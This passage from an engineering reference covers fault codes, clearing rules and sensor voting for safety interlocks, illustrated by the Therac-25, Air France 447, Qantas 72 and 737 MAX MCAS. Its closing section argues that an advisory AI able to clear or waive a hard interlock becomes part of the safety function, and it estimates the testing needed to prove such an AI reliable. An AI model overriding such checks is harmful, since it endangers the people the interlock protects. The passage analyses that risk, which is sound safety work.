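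*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, describes two ways the software could interrupt a treatment. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", she could press P, for "proceed", and the machine resumed with the same settings. She could do this up to five times before the machine suspended the treatment.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electrons, then corrected it. She edited so quickly that part of the software missed the change, leaving the machine's settings inconsistent. When she turned on the beam, the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. It showed a dose of 6 units, although she had requested 202. She pressed P, and the same thing happened. Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about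 200 for a typical treatment. He died five months after the accident. In April the same operator saw the same code while treating another man, who died within three weeks.

The operator could learn almost nothing from "Malfunction 54". The number referred to an electronic channel, and a sheet on the machine translated it as "dose input 2". According to Leveson and Turner, an AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. Continuing was safe after an underdose but could kill the patient after an overdose. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that the company originally meant these messages only for its own development work.

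The dose display supported the harmless explanation because the beam was so intense that it saturated the ion chambers measuring it, and they gave a low reading. An interlock cut off the beam after about 0.3 seconds, but the screen showed the shutdown as a low-priority interruption.

AECL probably put dose faults in the pause class because most of them were harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. Full resets would have taken hours on those days. But the class of a code has to suit the worst fault behind it, even if that fault is rare. If a clinic dismisses 20 pauses a day, or 5,000 in a working year, and one of them conceals an overdose, an operator who always presses P will be right 4,999 times and will have no reason from experience to suspect the other. One operator involved in an accident testified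 that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. She had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

### What a stricter fault class could have prevented

In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, paused with the message "H-tilt" and a reading of "no dose". The operator pressed P four times, and an AECL technician later estimated the patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL told its US users to stop treatment if "H-tilt" appeared with an incorrect dose, but the instruction did not cover Malfunction 54. In November, before the Tyler accidents, the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to make every dose-rate fault suspend treatment rather than pause it. AECL instead cut the number of retries allowed from five to three. A retry limit works when each retry is harmless, but a single retry on the Therac-25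 could deliver a massive overdose.

A suspend would have come too late to prevent the first exposure. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads in two attempts, instead of the 86 his doctors had prescribed. A mandatory reset after the first attempt would have roughly halved the dose, to about fifty times the prescribed amount.

The Therac-20 had the same software error as the machine in Tyler, but its hardware stopped the beam from turning on. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students edited treatments in unusual ways. A blown fuse gives even less information than "Malfunction 54", but an operator can't clear it from the keyboard.

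FDA required changes to both the hardware and how faults were classified. AECL had proposed that some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults should still only pause treatment, but FDA regarded these as safety interlocks and insisted that they suspend it. Under the final plan of July 1987, every interruption from the dose-measuring system suspended treatment, and the operator had to re-enter all the settings. AECL also agreed to replace the cryptic codes with meaningful messages and to add an independent circuit that stopped the beam after one high pulse. In the first version of the plan, only administrative staff could reset that circuit.

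### Classifying a measurement by how far anyone can use it

Several industrial standards attach a status to each measurement so that the receiving equipment can treat a broken sensor differently from one under test. NAMUR, an association of process-industry companies, recommends four device states in its document NE 107. They would apply to the pressure transmitter on the steam-heated vessel as follows.

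| NE 107 state | Example on the vessel | Is the reading usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The sensing element has broken | No |
| Check function | A technician is simulating 14 bar | Not until the test ends |
| Out of specification | The transmitter is hotter than its design allows | Perhaps, but probably with less accuracy |
| Maintenance required | A part is wearing out | Yes |

The equipment maker ABB explains the states by how far the user can trust the value. This has an advantage over sorting faults by cause, because an operator can know whether to use the reading without knowing what broke. According to NAMUR's *NE 107 has been revised* (2017), the current edition also ranks the states, because a device should show only one at a time. The instrument maker Endress+Hauser ranks failure first.

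NE 107 describes the condition of the device, not the process. A healthy transmitter that correctly measures 15 bar is in none of the four states, even though the interlock has tripped. "Limit exceeded" therefore needs its own code, and the plant's designers must decide what each device state triggers.

Avionics designers also distinguish a broken source from a working one that has no valid data. In the ARINC 429 standard for data links between aircraft systems, each measurement travels in a 32-bit word, and two of the bits can carry its status. AIM's *ARINC 429 Specification Tutorial* (2019) lists four codes for binary numbers: failure warning, no computed data, functional test and normal operation. "No computed data" means that the value is unreliable for a reason other than a system failure. For example, an airspeed system on a parked aircraft may be working but have no airflow to measure.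 A receiving computer can wait for that condition to pass, whereas a failure warning is a reason to switch to another source.

In a data word that carries a binary number, the two status bits are 00 for failure and 11 for normal, but these codes are reversed in a word made up of on/off signals. Equipment fills unused bits with zeros, so if nobody sets the status, a numerical word will count as a failure, which is the safer default, while an on/off word will count as normal.

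OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, grades values as good, uncertain or bad, with more detailed codes within each grade. OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* puts a failed sensor under "bad", and an inaccurate sensor or a value calculated from too few good sources under "uncertain". OPC Foundation's *7.38.1 General* requires software to check at least the grade before it uses a value, and to treat an undefined fourth grade as bad.

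But a value can be graded "good" even when nothing has checked the sensor. OPC Foundation's *7.11.5 StatusCode assigned to a value* requires a server that does not support status information to return "good" for everything. A value that someone has forced by hand can also be graded "good", with "local override" as the detailed code. If a technician forces the vessel's reading to 10 bar, a program that checks only the grade will accept it as a good measurement.

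PROFIsafe, a protocol that carries safety signals between field devices and a safety controller, determines what happens after a fault. When one input channel on a module fails, the module replaces its value with a safe one. According to ABB, the controller requests an acknowledgement once the fault has gone, and the device marks the channel as valid only after receiving it. More serious faults have wider effects. On one ABB product line, a communication error puts the whole module into its safe state, and a failed processor or memory test leads to a "safe stop" (ABB, 2017).

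The safe substitute value depends on what the signal means. SEW-Eurodrive's *Process input data (F-PI) substitute values* gives 0 as the substitute for every signal except the fault indicator, which normally changes to 1. On the vessel, 0 is safe if the signal means "pressure is below 14 bar", because a 0 then trips the interlock. If the signal is the pressure itself, a substitute of 0 bar looks like a cold vessel and the interlock does not trip. The logic then has to act on the channel's validity status as well as the pressure value.

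### When may a fault clear itself?

Unlike a latched fault, a self-clearing fault disappears when its condition ends. This works for brief faults that can hide only a small change in the process. If steam can raise the vessel's pressure by at most 1 bar per minute, a five-second gap in the transmitter's signal can hide a rise of less than 0.1 bar, so the logic can safely wait for the signal to return. If every such gap needed a reset, operators would soon press the reset button as automatically as the Therac-25 operators pressed P.

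A fault caused by a loose connector should not always clear itself. The connector may fail for two seconds in every minute and appear to work the rest of the time, so a self-clearing fault would disappear sixty times an hour without anyone repairing it. A sensible compromise is to let faults from short gaps in the signal clear themselves, but latch the fault after, say, the third gap in a shift.

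The fault codes "limit exceeded", "sensor failed" and "cause unknown" need different rules for clearing because they require different evidence. If the pressure really did pass 14 bar, the transmitter is working, and its reading can show that the pressure has fallen. If the transmitter has failed, a later reading of 10 bar could be correct or could come from a transmitter stuck at 10, so someone has to apply a known pressure and check the response.

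When the cause of a fault is unknown, nobody can say which measurement would show that the fault has gone. After the first accident in Tyler, two AECL engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54. An independent firm looked for an electrical fault and found none. The centre returned the machine to service on 7 April 1986, and the second accident happened four days later.

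Failing to reproduce a rare fault is weak evidence that it has gone. If a fault appears at random once in 500 operations, 50 test runs will miss it nine times out of ten, and it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Diagnosing the cause can be much quicker than repeating tests. The hospital's physicist worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and they found that fast editing triggered the fault. After enough practice, he could produce Malfunction 54 at will.

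A fault code is much easier to investigate if the equipment also stores the commands and readings that led up to it. Leveson and Turner recommend building such a record into the software from the start. When the Therac-25's users asked for a printed record in 1987, AECL replied that the machine did not have enough memory.

### Clearing rules for the pressure vessel

The rules below are an example written for this reference, not taken from any standard. They assume the vessel's interlock has a single transmitter, with a separate gauge for comparison.

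| Fault type | Automatic response | Evidence needed to clear it | Who may clear it | What an advisory component may contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit exceeded: a valid reading above 14 bar | Close the shutdown valve and latch | Pressure below the limit on both transmitter and gauge; cause of the rise found | Operator, once the logic permits a reset | Likely causes, based on the pressure trend |
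| Signal lost: no new readings | Wait five seconds, then close the valve and latch | Fresh readings that agree with the gauge | Logic, if the gap was short; operator, if the valve closed; technician, after three gaps in a shift | A warning that the gaps are becoming more frequent |
| Accuracy doubtful: transmitter out of specification | Sound an alarm; close the valve after ten minutes unless a bypass permit covers the repair | Calibration at several pressures, including 14 bar | Technician, with the supervisor's agreement | An estimate of when the drift began |
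| Sensor failed | Close the valve and latch | Repair or replacement, then a test that trips the interlock | Technician performs the test; supervisor releases the latch | The part most likely to have failed |
| Cause unknown | Close the valve and latch | A diagnosis, then the evidence for the fault it identifies | Safety-system engineer and a manager outside the shift | Similar past events and suggestions for tests |

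The harder the evidence is to judge, the more authority a person should need to clear the fault. An operator can see on the screen that the pressure has fallen. Deciding whether a diagnosis explains an unknown fault takes specialist knowledge, and the second signature should come from someone who is not responsible for that shift's production. If nobody finds the cause, the engineer may have to replace every suspect part and test the whole interlock. That could take days, which is a good reason to build equipment with better diagnostics so that fewer faults go unexplained.

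The ten-minute delay for doubtful accuracy is the weakest rule in the table. If the transmitter reads far too low, the vessel has no working interlock during that time, and at 1 bar per minute the pressure could rise from 10 bar to beyond the relief valve's setting. The delay is acceptable only if someone watches the separate gauge, as during a bypass. With several transmitters, voting would give the designer better options than closing the valve or waiting.

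None of the contributions in the last column changes the fault's type, which determines who may clear the fault. If an adviser could reclassify "cause unknown" as "signal lost", the logic might clear the fault without anyone investigating it. A program allowed to edit fault types is therefore not purely advisory. Moving a fault to a stricter category is less risky, although it can still cause needless shutdowns.

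### When the type is wrong

A false measurement can be more dangerous when its status code marks it as valid, because the receiving equipment is then more likely to act on it. On 7 October 2008, one of the three air data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending false values, including spikes in the angle at which the wing met the air. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in *Air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) failure* that the unit had not flagged these data as invalid. Two minutes after the false values began, the flight control computers responded to the spikes by pitching the aircraft down. The manoeuvre injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011).

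Besides using the status code, the computers compared the values from all three units and, if one differed significantly, held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds, according to FlightGlobal. In a very specific situation, however, several spikes from a single unit could get through and produce a nose-down command. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the calculation so that false data from one unit would no longer affect it. This was more useful than adding a fault code, because the unit had not detected its own fault.

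The spikes had no defined fault type because nobody had predicted them. The manufacturer's analysis of how the unit could fail did not identify this failure, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. There were only three known cases in 128 million operating hours, so ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to reveal the failure.

A strict default category helps only with unforeseen faults that the equipment detects. Suppose a plant's transmitters suffer 20 dangerous failures over ten years, and their self-checks detect 90% of them. Eighteen failures produce a code, and even an unfamiliar code can go into the "cause unknown" row, just as OPC UA software treats an undefined grade as bad. The other two produce normal-looking readings with a good status, so no clearing rule applies to them. The plant can find them only by testing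 the transmitters or comparing their readings with other measurements.

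## What should an interlock do when its sensors are degraded?

An interlock with a degraded sensor should lean towards tripping if the trip leads to a safe state that needs no measurement, as closing a steam valve does. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so designers usually withdraw the protection and leave the crew to fly without it, which has its own dangers. Extra sensors make the choice less urgent, and comparing them can expose a fault that no status code reports, but the designer still has to decide how much a doubtful sensor's vote should count.

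### What one faulty sensor does to a vote

Suppose the steam-heated vessel has three pressure transmitters, and the shutdown valve closes when any two of them read above 14 bar. Engineers write this rule as 2oo3, for two out of three. Let each transmitter miss a real overpressure with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The vote fails if at least two miss it, which has a probability of

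3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.0003. This covers only the sensors, since the logic and the valve can also fail.

If one transmitter reports a fault and the logic counts it as a vote to trip, either of the other two can close the valve. This 1oo2 voting fails only if both miss the overpressure, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.0001. If the logic ignores the faulty transmitter but still requires two votes, both of the others must agree. This 2oo2 voting fails if either one misses the overpressure, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. That is 67 times the failure probability with three healthy transmitters. It is also nearly twice that of a single transmitter, because either of two devices can now block the trip.

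Spurious trips follow the opposite pattern. Suppose each transmitter also has a 0.01 chance of reading falsely high during a given week. With three healthy transmitters, the probability of a spurious trip that week is 0.0003. If one transmitter is faulty, counting it as a vote to trip raises the probability to 0.0199, and ignoring it lowers the probability to 0.0001.

The better choice depends on how likely a real overpressure is before someone repairs the transmitter. If the control system fails dangerously 0.1 times a year and the repair takes a week, the chance of a dangerous rise in that week is about one in 520. Ignoring the transmitter adds 0.0198 to the chance of missing such a rise, while counting it as a vote to trip adds about the same amount to the chance of a spurious trip. Counting it as a vote to trip causes less expected harm if a missed overpressure is more than 520 times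 as harmful as a spurious trip. With the earlier ratio of a thousand, the logic should count the transmitter as a vote to trip. A working relief valve would again reverse the result.

Repair time matters here, as it does for a bypass. Using 2oo2 voting for one week a year raises the average probability of a missed overpressure from 0.0003 to about 0.0007.

If a second transmitter fails, the first rule counts that fault as the second vote and shuts off the steam at once. Under the other rule, the one remaining transmitter can't supply two votes, so the interlock can't trip unless the logic also lowers the number of votes it requires. A fourth sensor, as on the AP1000 reactor, avoids much of this trouble because ignoring one of four still leaves two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting.

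If a transmitter sticks at 10 bar without reporting a fault, the vote becomes 2oo2 even though nobody chose that. To expose the fault, the logic can sound an alarm whenever one reading differs from the other two by more than, say, half a bar.

### When one cause disables several sensors

All these figures depend on the transmitters failing independently. If the three share one thin pipe to the vessel and it plugs, they will all keep showing the old pressure while the real pressure climbs, and comparing them won't reveal the fault because their readings still agree.

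A common way to model this is to assign a fixed share of each sensor's failures to causes that affect all the sensors. If that share is a tenth, each transmitter has a 0.001 chance of failing together with the others and a 0.009 chance of failing alone.

| Faulty transmitter | Voting | Missed overpressure, independent | Missed, with common cause | Spurious trip, independent | Spurious, with common cause |
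|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2oo3 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Counted as a vote to trip | 1oo2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
| Ignored | 2oo2 | 0.0199 | 0.0189 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

The common cause makes 2oo3 voting four times as likely to miss an overpressure and 1oo2 voting eleven times as likely, but it barely changes 2oo2, which was already poor. Because of it, the interlock will miss at least one overpressure in a thousand, however many identical transmitters the plant adds to that pipe. A transmitter on a separate pipe, or one that works on a different principle, can bring the rate below that.

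### Air France 447: three speeds lost together

An Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face the airflow. Each probe supplies a separate computer. According to the 2012 report on Air France flight 447 by BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds. For readings of 275, 275 and 60 knots, the median is 275 and the mean is 203. If one speed strays too far from the other two, the computers discard it and average the remaining pair. If those two disagree too much, the computers reject them as well and change the control law.

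The new law, called alternate law, warns the pilot of a stall but no longer prevents one. The computers also change law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check does not depend on disagreement between the probes, so it can detect several of them icing up together.

On 1 June 2009, flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard, with the captain resting and two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. The left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but in less than a minute the aircraft had left its flight envelope.

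The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. As the stall deepened, the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) passed 40 degrees and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed the logic treats the angle readings as invalid, because the sensors need airflow to work and could otherwise set off false warnings. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute.

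When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he appears to have reacted by pulling up, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning. The recording ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and nobody survived.

The 60-knot rule is sensible on the ground, but in flight it silenced the stall warning when a measurement was missing. It would have helped to latch the warning in flight, so that it continued until a valid reading showed a safe angle. It would then have sounded throughout the fall. BEA recommended that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) review how the warning works at very low measured speeds. However, the silence did not cause the stall. The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of warning, and BEA thought it was doubtless too late to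 recover by the time the captain returned, about when the warning first stopped.

The handover to the crew had gone wrong earlier. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but they did not report this to the pilots. The screen listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of flight control law. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times without any action by the crew. Four seconds before the long stall warning began, it reappeared and showed a slight nose-up correction. The autopilot, by contrast, stayed off unless someone pressed a button. BEA asked EASA to consider whether the flight director should also stay off after a fault until the crew turned it back on.

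Withdrawing a protection is safe only if the crew can do without it, and the evidence on that is mixed. After the accident, EASA test pilots tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the existing "major" severity rating. But test pilots know what is coming. BEA found that crews in earlier airspeed failures had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as spurious, and it expected other crews to do the same. It said that relying on the crew was open to a "common failure mode", because a crew too surprised to control the aircraft also cannot diagnose the fault. The crew is therefore not an independent layer of protection when the sensor failure itself confuses them.

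After the accident, EASA banned the type of probe used on flight 447 and allowed each aircraft only one of the same maker's newer probes, so a weakness confined to the newer type could not block all three. Air France later fitted another maker's probe in all three positions, so its aircraft no longer had a mix of designs.

Responsibility for the handover is still in dispute. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain within which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

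### Qantas 72: two good sensors and one bad one

In 2008, the A330 operating Qantas flight 72 pitched down in response to false angle-of-attack values marked as valid. Two of its three air data units worked normally throughout the flight. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the third had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another.

The computers handled angle of attack differently from airspeed. When all three values agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. When a reading strayed, they replaced it with a stored value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike came just as that period ended, they could act on the false reading. The first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, yet it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A milder one followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds later.

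Taking the median would have filtered out every one of these spikes, because the median of three readings always lies between the two good ones. Another remedy is to exclude a rejected sensor from the calculation until it has agreed with the others for some time. A stored value can reasonably replace the sensor's reading for a second or so, but the sensor may still be faulty when that value expires.

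The designers had used peer reviews, simulations and a formal safety assessment in 1991 and 1992, but none of these exposed the weakness. This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that the ATSB found to be within what certification allowed for an effect of that severity. When failures are that rare, it is safer to choose a voting rule that provably prevents any single sensor from controlling the result, whatever it sends.

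### The 737 MAX: why a function may stand down

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engine housings than earlier 737s, which made it too easy to raise the nose further when the aircraft was close to a stall. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* says that a pilot who knew about this could fly the aircraft perfectly well, but that the aircraft did not meet the certification rules. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down at high angles of attack. MCAS is a handling aid rather than an interlock, but it acts without the pilot's consent, and its original design relied on one angle-of-attack sensor.

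False readings from that sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, FAA (2020), lists the use of a single sensor as its first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as its second. When the pilots trimmed the nose back up, their input reset MCAS, which could then push the nose down again on the same false reading. Their correction worked like the reset button on an interlock, except that nothing checked whether the false reading had cleared.

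The new MCAS software compares both of the aircraft's sensors and, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing's *737 Updates* adds that MCAS now activates only once and never pushes harder than the pilot can counteract with the control column. The FAA also required an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagree, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

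In voting terms, Boeing moved from a single sensor to 2oo2. With the illustrative probability of 0.01 for each sensor, false activations fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the chance that MCAS does not act when it should rises from 0.01 to 0.0199. That trade would be bad for the pressure vessel, but it is good for MCAS because losing MCAS leaves an aircraft that handles slightly worse near a stall, while a false activation can lead to a crash. Two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the design works only because it is acceptable for MCAS to stay off when they disagree. It also does not protect against a single cause that pushes both sensors to the same false angle.

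### Can an estimated value replace a failed sensor?

When a sensor fails, the interlock could estimate the missing reading instead of tripping immediately or ignoring the sensor. The simplest method is to assume the worst case. Suppose a vessel's interlock trips at 14 bar, the last good reading was 10 bar, and steam can raise the pressure by at most 1 bar per minute. The interlock could assume the pressure is rising at that maximum rate and trip four minutes after the last good reading unless a technician restores the signal first. If the last reading and the maximum rate are correct, the interlock may trip unnecessarily but will not trip too late.

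A physical model can supply an estimate for longer. If the vessel contains only boiling water and steam, the temperature determines the pressure, and 195°C corresponds to 14 bar (absolute). A soft sensor also calculates a quantity from other measurements, using a formula or a trained program. Training the program on years of plant records is attractive when nobody can write down the physics.

The case for giving such an estimate a vote is stronger than it may seem. Suppose one of the three transmitters has failed, and the estimate is wrong one time in twenty in either direction, independently of the other two. With 2oo3 voting, the interlock misses an overpressure if both transmitters miss it, or if one of them and the estimate miss it:

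0.01² + 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0011.

Even with this mediocre estimate, a missed overpressure is 18 times less likely than if the interlock ignored the failed transmitter, and a spurious trip is 18 times less likely than if it counted the failed transmitter as a vote to trip.

But the estimate makes a missed overpressure eleven times more likely than the cautious rule does, because it can outvote a good transmitter that correctly signals a trip. If a tenth of transmitter failures have a common cause that does not affect the estimate, the difference shrinks to less than a factor of two. For a plant where spurious trips are expensive, the added risk could be acceptable.

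All of this depends on the estimate being independent of the remaining transmitters. Suppose the model takes most of its information from transmitter A. If A misses the overpressure, the estimate does too, and the two outvote transmitter B. If A detects it, the estimate agrees and the valve closes. Transmitter A therefore decides the vote alone, with a failure probability of 0.01, nine times the calculated value. The screen would still show three values in good agreement.

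On the A330, one bad air data input can affect other readings. BEA calculated what the aircraft's systems would indicate if ice in a Pitot probe lowered the measured speed in normal cruise.

| Quantity | True value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed shown to the pilot | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside air temperature | −54°C | −31°C |
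| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The ice that caused the false airspeed reading would also have corrupted the altitude, temperature and wind values. A program trained to estimate airspeed from those three values might therefore confirm the false reading.

The inertial units measure ground speed without the probes, so they allow an independent estimate of airspeed. In this case, adding the forecast headwind to the ground speed of 431 knots gives a true airspeed of 461 knots, which shows that the 182 reading is false. But if the forecast is wrong by 50 knots, the estimate is off by about 30 knots in the airspeed shown on the pilot's display, and in cruise the stall warning begins only about 40 knots below normal speed. The estimate is therefore accurate enough to reject a blocked probe, but too rough to let a pilot or a computer fly close to the limit.

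Models also fail when the plant doesn't match the model's assumptions. If trapped air contributes 2 bar of the pressure in the steam vessel, the temperature at 14 bar is only about 188°C, and the steam formula gives 12 bar. The estimate is dangerously low by 2 bar, even though the thermometer is accurate and independent of the transmitters.

This problem is worse for a trained program, because it learns mostly from normal operation. Ten years of readings taken every minute come to more than five million, but if the pressure rose dangerously only once in that time, only a few of those readings may be above 12 bar. A small average error over all of them is almost no evidence that the program's estimates are accurate at 14 bar. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one overpressure in twenty, it would have to detect 59 in a row, which would take 590 years at one every ten years.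 Engineers can raise the pressure deliberately or use a simulation, but these tests cover only the conditions they thought of.

Recent work with AI in simulated plants does not yet answer this objection. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) models a chemical plant in which a pressure sensor can develop a bias, and tests agents based on language models that respond to faults. One configuration checks each proposed action on a digital twin, a simulation that predicts how the plant will respond. The twin matches the simulated plant exactly, which allows a fair comparison of checking methods but leaves out the effect of a wrong model. The agents also work above 11 separate interlocks that they cannot bypass, so the experiment does not test whether an estimate can replace an interlock's own sensor.

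On this evidence, a learned estimate can safely be used to raise an alarm when a transmitter's reading drifts away from it, and to add a vote to trip. It should not count as a vote to keep the steam on until someone has shown which inputs it shares with the remaining transmitters and how it behaves near the trip limit.

### Is there a safe state that needs no sensor?

The steam vessel has a safe state that the interlock can reach without the sensor. The shutdown valve can close without a pressure reading and stay closed for as long as the repair takes. The logic should therefore count a failed transmitter as a vote to trip, unless spurious trips are frequent enough to cause serious harm themselves. A vessel with a heat-producing reaction may also have such a state if full cooling does no damage, because the plant can turn on the cooling without measuring the temperature.

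Other systems have a safe state only for a limited time. When an insulin pump loses its glucose sensor, it can fall back on a preset rate for some hours. Flight 447 also had such a state. BEA reports that blocked probes usually clear within one or two minutes, and that alternate law keeps an aircraft practically level without nose-up or nose-down input from the pilot. The inertial units still showed how far the nose was above the horizon. The emergency procedure advised holding that angle and setting suitable engine thrust, which required none of the failed sensors.

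If a system has a state that is safe for a limited time, the designer can program the interlock to enter it automatically, start a timer and tell the operator which measurement has failed. The operator can then diagnose the fault without also having to stabilise the system. If no state is safe for even a minute, changing the sensor voting rule only exchanges one dangerous failure for another, and the designer needs sensors that are unlikely to fail together.

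## May an advisory AI waive or clear a hard interlock?

An advisory AI should not be able to waive or clear a hard interlock, because a program with that power is no longer advisory. It is part of the protection, and engineers have to assess it as they would a transmitter or a valve. This does not rule out AI in safety systems for ever, but the proof that such a program would need is far beyond what most plants can collect. The argument has four steps:

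1. A component whose output can lift a trip can defeat the safety function.
2. A component that the safety function obeys in this way is part of that function.
3. Every part of a safety function must be reliable and independent enough for the whole to do its job.
4. A component that has to meet those requirements is protective, whatever its supplier calls it.

### When can a program defeat the interlock?

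Suppose the pressure in the steam-heated vessel has passed 14 bar and the shutdown valve has closed. An AI that can only press the reset button can do little harm, because the button has no effect until the interlock's own transmitter reads below the limit.

An AI that clears spurious trips needs more power than this. A transmitter that has failed high still reads above 14 bar when the AI diagnoses the fault, so to restart the steam, the AI has to make the logic disregard its own sensor. This is a bypass, although a supplier might call it clearing a false trip, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the valve opens during a real overpressure. An AI that can raise the trip limit, or mark a good transmitter as failed so that the logic ignores its vote, has much the same power.

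Even an ordinary reset can be dangerous if the interlock does not measure the hazard itself. The interlocks at Sterigenics measured pressure, not gas, so their readings could not have shown that the chamber still held ethylene oxide.

### Does that make the program part of the safety function?

An AI that can waive an interlock would be part of it, because designers would connect the AI on purpose and program the interlock's logic to obey it. The valve would then stay shut only if the AI's answer was correct. Other things can defeat an interlock without being part of it. A forklift can crush the transmitter's cable, for example, but designers route the cable away from forklifts and don't assign them a SIL.

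Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, reaches a similar conclusion by tracing causes. He treats an AI model as an oracle when other software consults it. If its answers can contribute to a hazard, the designers must know which queries the software will send it and argue that the model answers them accurately. The vessel's AI only has to answer whether a trip is spurious, and its answers matter most for safety when the trip is real.

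Independent checks by the safety logic can keep the AI outside the safety function. US nuclear guidance, NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009), allows outside equipment to reset a safety command only if the safety system can itself determine that the function has been achieved. It does not accept an outside reset if the decision needs an operator's judgement. Under such a rule the AI's diagnosis cannot open the valve, whether it is right or wrong, which removes most of the reason for giving the AI a connection.

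Having an operator approve each clearance helps only as far as the operator can check the diagnosis against other evidence.

### How reliable would the AI have to be?

Let *w* be the share of real trips that the AI wrongly clears. The protection now fails if the interlock does not act, or if it acts and the AI then lifts the trip:

PFD(with AI) = PFD + (1 − PFD) × *w*.

For an interlock with a PFD of 0.002 and an AI that wrongly clears 2% of real trips, this gives a combined PFD of 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.02, or about 0.022. The protection fails eleven times as often and drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The AI causes ten in eleven of the failures, so a better valve or transmitter would hardly help.

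The AI's error rate can be higher than the interlock's own 0.002, as long as the total stays within the band that the risk assessment requires. For SIL 2, the AI may wrongly clear no more than about one real trip in 125. If the assessment requires only SIL 1, a plant with this interlock could on paper accept the 2%.

The plant also has to show that the AI is this reliable. If the true rate of wrong clearances were *w*, the chance of *n* real trips in a row without an error would be (1 − *w*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *w*, the plant needs an *n* large enough to bring that chance down to 5%.

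| Real trips wrongly cleared | PFD with AI | Band | Error-free real trips needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 | SIL 2 | about 3,000 |
| 0.8% | 0.010 | Limit of SIL 2 | about 370 |
| 2% | 0.022 | SIL 1 | about 150 |
| 10% | 0.102 | Below SIL 1 | about 30 |

With the failure rates assumed earlier for the controller and the operator, a real overpressure reaches the vessel's interlock about once a century. Collecting 3,000 real trips would therefore take 300,000 years on one vessel, or 300 years on a thousand identical vessels.

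A simulator can produce 3,000 trips in a day, but the calculation holds only if the trips are independent and representative. Suppose engineers write 30 fault scenarios and run each with 100 small variations. If the AI tends to get a whole scenario right or wrong, they have only about 30 independent tests, enough to show only that the error rate is below roughly 10%. The scenarios also cover only the faults somebody thought of. Replaying recorded trips from many plants would help with this, provided the developers had not trained the AI on the same records.

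A supplier's figure for overall accuracy cannot replace these tests either. If a transmitter reads falsely high in one week out of a hundred, as assumed earlier, the vessel has a spurious trip about every two years, and about 98% of its trips are spurious. A program that always answered "spurious" would therefore be right about 98% of the time, but it would clear every real trip.

Even 3,000 successes might not be enough evidence. Ladkin notes that the techniques in IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, do not handle "black box" software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software is controversial. The count also applies only to the version tested, so if a supplier updated the model every few months, the plant would have to restart the count each time.

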